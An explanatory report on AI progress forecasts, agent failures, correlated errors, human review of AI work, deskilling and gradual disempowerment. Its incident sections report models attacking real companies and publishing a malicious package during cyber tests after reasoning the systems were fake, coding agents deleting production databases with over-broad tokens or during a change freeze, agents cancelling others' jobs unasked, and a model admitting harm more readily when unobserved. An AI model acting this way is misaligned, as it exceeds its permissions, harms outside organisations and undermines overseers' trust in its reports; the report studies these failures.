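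The group has since revised its dates in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

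The group has also changed its methods. It used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer, or whether any horizon would be enough. In August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Under their most aggressive model at that time, the 1.7-fold speed-up in research they now infer for November had less than a 4% chance of happening. Either progress changed abruptly within three months, the model was wrong, or the new estimate is too high. They are right to update on strong evidence, but such a large surprise is also a reason to seek a second measurement.

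### What the panel meant by 2050

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for what it calls artificial general intelligence. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecasts are for when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

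The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that it happens, treating the expert medians as one person's beliefs gives a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). The chance is 20% by 2039 and passes 50% in the late 2050s.

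The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before many of the models discussed in earlier sections were released. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos that nearly matched this forecast, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

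### Capability, definition and adoption

Part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from their different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company, at great expense, and be of no use to an accountant. The panel's system has to be on sale, affordable and good at every office occupation. Someone could expect the first in 2027 and the second much later without contradicting themselves.

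That does not fully reconcile the forecasts. AI that can automate all white-collar work would have to be at least as capable as the panel's milestone requires. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's medians imply a 20% chance of reaching its own milestone by 2039. The conditions on price and availability could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly one this long. The date of the survey doesn't seem to explain the gap either, unless the panel would now answer very differently. In the nine months before the survey, experts had only slightly raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. The two groups disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable, and above all about whether AI that speeds up AI research will lead to much faster progress.

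Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the results. For example, even if AI finds promising drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want to know which parts of drug testing could safely become quicker.

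They also question the evidence on capability. In their view, AI has improved rapidly on tasks that are easy to check, but there is a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The study dates from July, before GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may do better. But it covers open-ended work, which METR's evidence from tasks with clear answers largely leaves out. If agents produce research that such reviewers accept, the case for 2027 will be much stronger.

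The surveys partly support the argument about adoption. The share of American workers using generative AI was almost the same in August 2026 as in November 2025, although the models had improved greatly. But Anthropic's agents were working several hours for every hour its employees worked. Adoption can evidently be fast where staff know the tools and can check the results, as they can in AI research. The pace of adoption in hospitals and accounts departments is therefore weak evidence about AI companies, and vice versa.

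### Forecasts in working hours

None of these forecasts gives a share of working hours. MIT's projection for 2030 is a success rate on text tasks, and the Claude users predicted the share of tasks AI could do. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues come closer to forecasting economic effects. Over three years, they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Even the fall in employment that executives expect is very small compared with a forecast that AI might automate all white-collar work within 14 months.

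The survey's 5.3% of hours would pass 50% in late 2029 if it doubled every year, but not until 2071 if it rose by one percentage point a year. The share fell between May and August, which gives no reason to prefer either projection.

The measure could also fall as AI takes over more work. When the billing clerk drafts an invoice with a chatbot, the time counts as hours spent using AI. Once AI drafts it without her, those hours disappear from the survey, even though AI does more of the job. To forecast AI's share of work in hours, forecasters would have to count the time people would have needed without AI, and they would have to estimate that time for work people no longer do.

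## Failures of AI agents in live systems and in teams

A forecast of AI's share of working hours leaves out the hours people will spend fixing AI's mistakes. Most public knowledge about such mistakes in live systems comes from case reports, which can show how a failure unfolded but not how often such failures happen, partly because some never become public.

### Models that treated the internet as a simulation

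On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other.

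The earliest incidents date from April. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In each run, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A third model, used only for internal research, broke into a company's application but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

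This was possible because nobody had confirmed that the exercises were sealed off or watched the logs as the models worked, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

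In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It revised that view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model usually kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model saw the same computer output without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The false statement in the instructions therefore explains only part of what happened.

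The assessment also added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

These searches show how hard it is to turn cases into a rate. The first found six runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. A search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to seven, or one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures can all be correct because the rate depends on how often a model gets into such a situation, which nobody knows for ordinary work.

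### Two deleted databases

Failures in ordinary business operations can start with small oversights. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes how he lost an online course platform while using the agent Claude Code. The agent was running Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a file listing what exists.

1. Grigorev wanted to save $5 to $10 a month by setting up a new website alongside the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.
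2. At about 10 pm on February 26, he had the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The file was still on his old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over his old files, and the agent put the old list back in place without his noticing.
4. The agent proposed having Terraform delete everything on its list, which it described as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought the list contained only the duplicates and did not intervene. The command deleted the platform, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.
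5. He paid for faster support. Amazon's cloud staff found a backup that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev blames himself for delegating commands he should have checked. He now runs every destructive command himself, keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and tests every day that one of them can be restored.

The second deletion happened at PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database on April 24, 2026, with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer.

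PocketOS's founder wrote in a post, quoted by The Daily WTF, that the company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Railway offered tokens with narrower access but concedes that its set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of deletion.

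TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes the agent's reply when the founder asked why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy. The agent's explanation may be right, but an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what caused an action, and the record of permissions and commands is more reliable. A model's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

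In an earlier case, which Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

People also disagree about which failures to attribute to AI. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage in December 2025 by deciding to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a harmful action and misconfigured permissions can allow it.

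AI can also contribute to outages without an agent doing anything wrong. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, air travel and the National Security Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites reports that organisations had overloaded their systems by rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. A count of "AI incidents" that includes both these outages and deletions by agents would be a poor measure of how reliable agents are.

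### A thousand errors a day, or a million at once

Even a very reliable agent makes many mistakes if it does enough work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and get 0.1% of them wrong. If each of those 1,000 daily errors takes five minutes to correct, the company needs about ten people to fix them.

This assumes that the errors are independent. If all the agents are copies of one model, they could make no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000, and then on the remaining day all misread all of one supplier's invoices because the supplier had changed the format.

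| | Typical day | Worst day in 1,000 | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Errors shared by all copies | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The average is the same, but the ten people would need about four years to correct the errors from the bad day. A month of testing would probably find no errors. As with Waymo's cars, a single fix can correct every copy, but someone has to notice the problem before it causes damage.

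Shared errors also make a second agent less useful as a check. Suppose two agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability e, and a person looks at every case where they disagree. Only the cases where both are wrong get through. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability of this is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If e is 0.1%, independent agents would let through one error in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.40, they would let through about 400, and with 0.68, about 680.

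Those two correlations come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, who tested four families of small language models on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

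N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, or about 1.5. In simulated betting markets, accuracy was about the same with 40 copies as with five. The models had error rates far above 0.1%, so the correlation may be different for rare mistakes in routine work.

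Using models from different companies protects against errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so a company that pairs the two best models may get less protection than it would from a less similar pair.

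*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But this method can overstate how alike the models are. If two forecasters independently give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, both have the same error, even though neither reasoned badly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly points out that two unrelated models may both fail because a question is hard. But when a company uses one model to check another, an error that both make gets through whatever the cause.

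### When every agent makes the same good choice

Agents that behave identically can waste capacity even when none of them makes an error. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two simulated servers. One had just recovered from a failure and could take six jobs, and the other could take two. Nine agents each had one job left. When the agents were copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 and learned that a job had succeeded on the recovered server, all nine chose that server in every one of 24 trials. The other server sat idle, so six jobs got done instead of a possible eight.

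Each agent had used correct information sensibly, but none had a reason to act differently from the others, so better information about the servers would not have fixed the problem. In further tests with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups of agents spread the jobs out and completed more of them when each agent was given a different number, without being told what it was for.

### Safer single agents

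Newer models behave more safely in at least some controlled tests. In OpenAI's internal test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes in 22.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 11.5%. OpenAI chose difficult tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday work. OpenAI also designed the test and ran it on its own models, so the comparison with Anthropic's models deserves more caution than the one between OpenAI's two models.

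OpenAI's products also have an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions. With it, harmful outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, the older model, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, the newer one. Astra's remaining failures may be harder to recognise, though its drop could also be due to chance.

### Why teams can be less safe than one agent

A good result for a single agent does not guarantee a safe team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each patient treated and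 $500 for each one sent home, that costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

A single agent did the whole job in one condition, while in the other a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. A model's result on one team task is a poor guide to its result on another, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, on a second task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

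Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

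Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to have the manager write out the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent the safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program. Together, these measures brought teams close to the single agent's level on most models. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so teams may do better when safety doesn't conflict with other goals.

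The agents in the sepsis teams did harm by staying within their tasks, but telling every agent to fix whatever looks wrong would also be risky, since the PocketOS agent did damage by going beyond its task. Giving one agent explicit responsibility for the whole job avoids having to choose between these risks for every agent.

Agents that work for different people face a further problem, because they do not share a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were:

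| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Patients needing urgent appointments | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without reading it.

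Larger teams could also stall. In the computing-budget setting, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents running on GPT models sometimes cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

The remedies differed by setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget. For group orders, an automatic check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages worked much better than a lead. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 73% honoured the request with this check, compared with 46% without any change. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. Separate agents can therefore outperform a shared one, but someone has to set the rules. People whose agents meet in a shared calendar may have no common manager to set them. A shared agent also has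 to see everyone's requests, which some people will not want.

### Fewer errors, more actions and wider permissions

The expected damage from a company's agents is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate and by the average damage per error. A fall in the error rate can therefore disappear in the total, as in this invented example:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 million | 10 million |
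| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Time to repair each | 10 minutes | 10 minutes for 950, ten hours for 50 |
| Total repair time | 167 hours | 658 hours |

The agents make a tenth as many mistakes per action as last year but take ten times as many actions, so the total number of mistakes stays the same. The company now lets them change live systems, so a few of those mistakes are serious, and total repair time almost quadruples.

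OpenAI's results suggest that the error rate can fall about ninefold from one model to the next, at least on its own test. The volume of work could grow just as fast, since people still use AI for only a small share of their working hours and one person can run many agents at once. It is too early to say which will change faster. Companies have the most direct control over the third factor, the damage per error. A token with narrower permissions or a 48-hour delay would have prevented the PocketOS outage, even with the same model.

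But some of the work that companies may hand over next requires wide permissions. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make agents the first to respond when a live system fails. Tane has started a company based on the proposal. The agents would investigate, repair what they could, and call a person only when stuck. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system, because the agent would take the actions that keep the system running. An agent in that role must be able to restart servers and change settings immediately, often when the system is already behaving strangely. A delay on deletions would still protect the data, but would not stop the agent from turning a small fault into a long outage.

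## Supervision, skill and dependence when AI does most of the work

If agents respond first to failures in a live system and call a person only when they are stuck, that person has to work out what the agents got wrong and may have to repair the system by hand. Both are harder for people who rarely do the work themselves. The organisation also has to keep running when its agents are unavailable, which is difficult if it no longer employs the people who used to do the job.

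### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer and to discount evidence against it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag.

Rare errors are especially hard to watch for. Suppose a billing clerk checks 50 AI-drafted invoices a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will come across an error about once a month, and almost all her other checks will turn out to have been unnecessary. If she wrongly suspects 1% of the correct invoices, she will raise about ten false alarms for each real error, so she may start to distrust her own suspicions. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

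Agreeing with an AI can also feel safer than overruling it, because an expert who wrongly overrules it has to defend the decision. The computer scientist Allan Tucker makes this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answers. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. The doctors evidently weren't copying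 the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible test in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

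Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A company therefore can't assume that people who use agents a lot are good at checking the agents' work.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

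The participants did not have to maintain the code, and developers who do may check it more carefully. However, a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect, and staying alert would be harder with a good agent that makes such mistakes in only one task out of a hundred.

### Twice the code and no more reversals

The best evidence that weaker checking may do little harm comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Active developers proposed an average of 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

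The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment both before and after. For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on about 65 of those, up from 39, so they did more reviewing in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

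Some of the silent approvals may reflect the diffusion of responsibility seen in teams of agents. The AI reviewers could also be too lenient, as the automated judge of freelance projects was.

Reversals are a poor measure of hidden damage. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than patching it. Suppose 1,000 changes contain ten obvious faults and 20 hidden ones, and developers reverse only the changes with obvious faults. If weaker review lets through 40 hidden faults instead of 20, the reversal rate is still 1%. A hidden fault might be a security hole, or working code that nobody understands well enough to change safely. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage.

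Other organisations also have less human review of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

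### Colonoscopies without the AI

People need skill to check an AI's work, and that skill may fade if AI does most of the tasks. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 examinations they performed without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence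 interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

One possible explanation is that doctors search less thoroughly when they expect the AI to mark growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled less far across the image when the AI was on.

The Polish study was observational, so other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including the AI-assisted ones, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but not for workload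 or inspection time.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 27.6 years of experience and still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so a change in habits seems more likely than forgetting within three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall, but they were too rare for this to be reassuring.

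Later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years. Doctors' detection rate in unassisted examinations did not fall, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

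*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is below that interval, so a fall that large is unlikely on the Norwegian measure. But the measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not show whether doctors missed more of them.

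The later evidence leans against a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors, but none of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI and then compared their unaided performance. In a reply published with letters about their study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for such trials.

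### How beginners learn

Those experienced doctors learned their skills before AI arrived. Beginners may never learn them if AI does the tasks people used to practise on. There is randomised evidence on this, but only from short experiments.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. Developers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between the developers.

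Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people. In the second trial, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes. Some had help from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. On those problems, the AI group got 71% right and the others, who had worked without AI throughout, got 77%. In the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The test came immediately after the AI was removed, so part of the gap may be a passing effect of losing it suddenly.

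A manager may not notice when a trainee is learning little. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a trainee by AI-assisted reports could make the same mistake.

AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. Learners get feedback on their own search when an AI marks a growth they missed, but they have little left to attempt when it writes a whole program for them. In a survey reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri,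 2026), 37% of answers from 331 Microsoft developers described work that had previously been beyond their reach, though being able to deliver such work with AI doesn't mean they can check it.

These studies don't show what happens over the first five years of a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but not on the scale of a whole workforce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer by following 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for elite contests. The data can't show whether AI slowed the others down or whether less committed learners relied on it more.

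Employers also have less reason to train beginners. A junior lawyer who drafts routine contracts earns the firm money while learning. If AI drafts the contracts, training the lawyer costs the firm money, and a rival may hire the lawyer once trained. Each firm can save money by leaving training to others, even if all of them later need experienced people to supervise AI.

### Taking work back

An organisation that has cut its staff may be unable to do the work itself when its AI stops. Suppose 20 clerks at an insurer used to settle 100 claims a day, and five clerks now settle the same number with AI. During an outage, the five can settle only 25 a day, so a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 375 claims. If the insurer can settle 110 claims a day once the AI is restored, and 100 new ones arrive each day, clearing the backlog takes about 38 working days. It takes longer if the clerks have become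 slower at working without AI. Hiring more clerks could take months.

Recovery from large outages can depend on manual work. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, Microsoft estimated. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took some organisations days. The outage did not involve AI, but a faulty update to a widely used model could also affect thousands of firms at once.

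Access can also end for political reasons. The US government interrupted the Remote Labor Index evaluation when it restricted access to Claude Fable 5. The interruption did little harm, but a firm using the model to process invoices would have needed a replacement immediately. Another company's model can fill in only if the firm has already tested it with the firm's own instructions and software. A second supplier protects better against outages than against errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

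Missing records can also make it hard for a firm to take work back from AI. Experienced clerks know which customers need a phone call and which contract terms the software gets wrong, but much of this may never have been written down, in which case the firm loses it when they leave. Giving work to AI can also improve the records, because agents need instructions. The developers in Choudhuri's survey reported documenting unwritten knowledge so that AI could use it. Those notes help a firm take work back if people can read them and they are not locked inside one supplier's product.

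### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar concern to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can withhold their labour, taxes or service. If AI does most of the work, institutions can ignore people more easily. Competition pushes each firm and government to hand more work to AI, even if they would all prefer to slow down. Losses in one area can then weaken people in another. For example, companies that depend little on human labour could use their profits to lobby against labour laws.

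Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Their argument is theoretical and can't be tested with current data, because Americans use generative AI for only about 5% of their working hours. Oil states are a rough comparison. A government funded by oil revenue needs its taxpayers less, and some such governments are repressive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

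*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass job losses could bring a recession, unrest or strict regulation, any of which might slow AI while people still had influence. This makes a steady loss of power less likely, though the disruption could itself do serious harm.

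Another objection is that pensioners do little paid work but keep considerable influence through votes and savings. But they live in societies that still depend on other people's labour. The disagreement is largely about whether voting and property rights would survive if hardly anyone's labour were needed. Countries with strong courts and elections would probably keep those rights longer, but no country has been in that position.

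### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-tested remedies for automation bias change how people check the AI's work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone, but could increase it when checking was harder. A better display alone is not enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

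Checking a random sample is better at finding repeated errors than at stopping individual ones. If a clerk checks 1% of invoices, a single wrong invoice has a 99% chance of getting through. If the same error affects 300 invoices, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is in the sample. The clerk also has to recognise the error. If she spots only 39% of the errors she sees, like the programmers in the experiment, the error has to affect about 770 invoices for her to have a 95% chance of catching it.

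A company can plant known errors to measure how well its staff check work, then tell them which ones they missed. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second round, though practice may explain part of the gain.

People can also check less work when they focus on the riskiest parts. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to predict.

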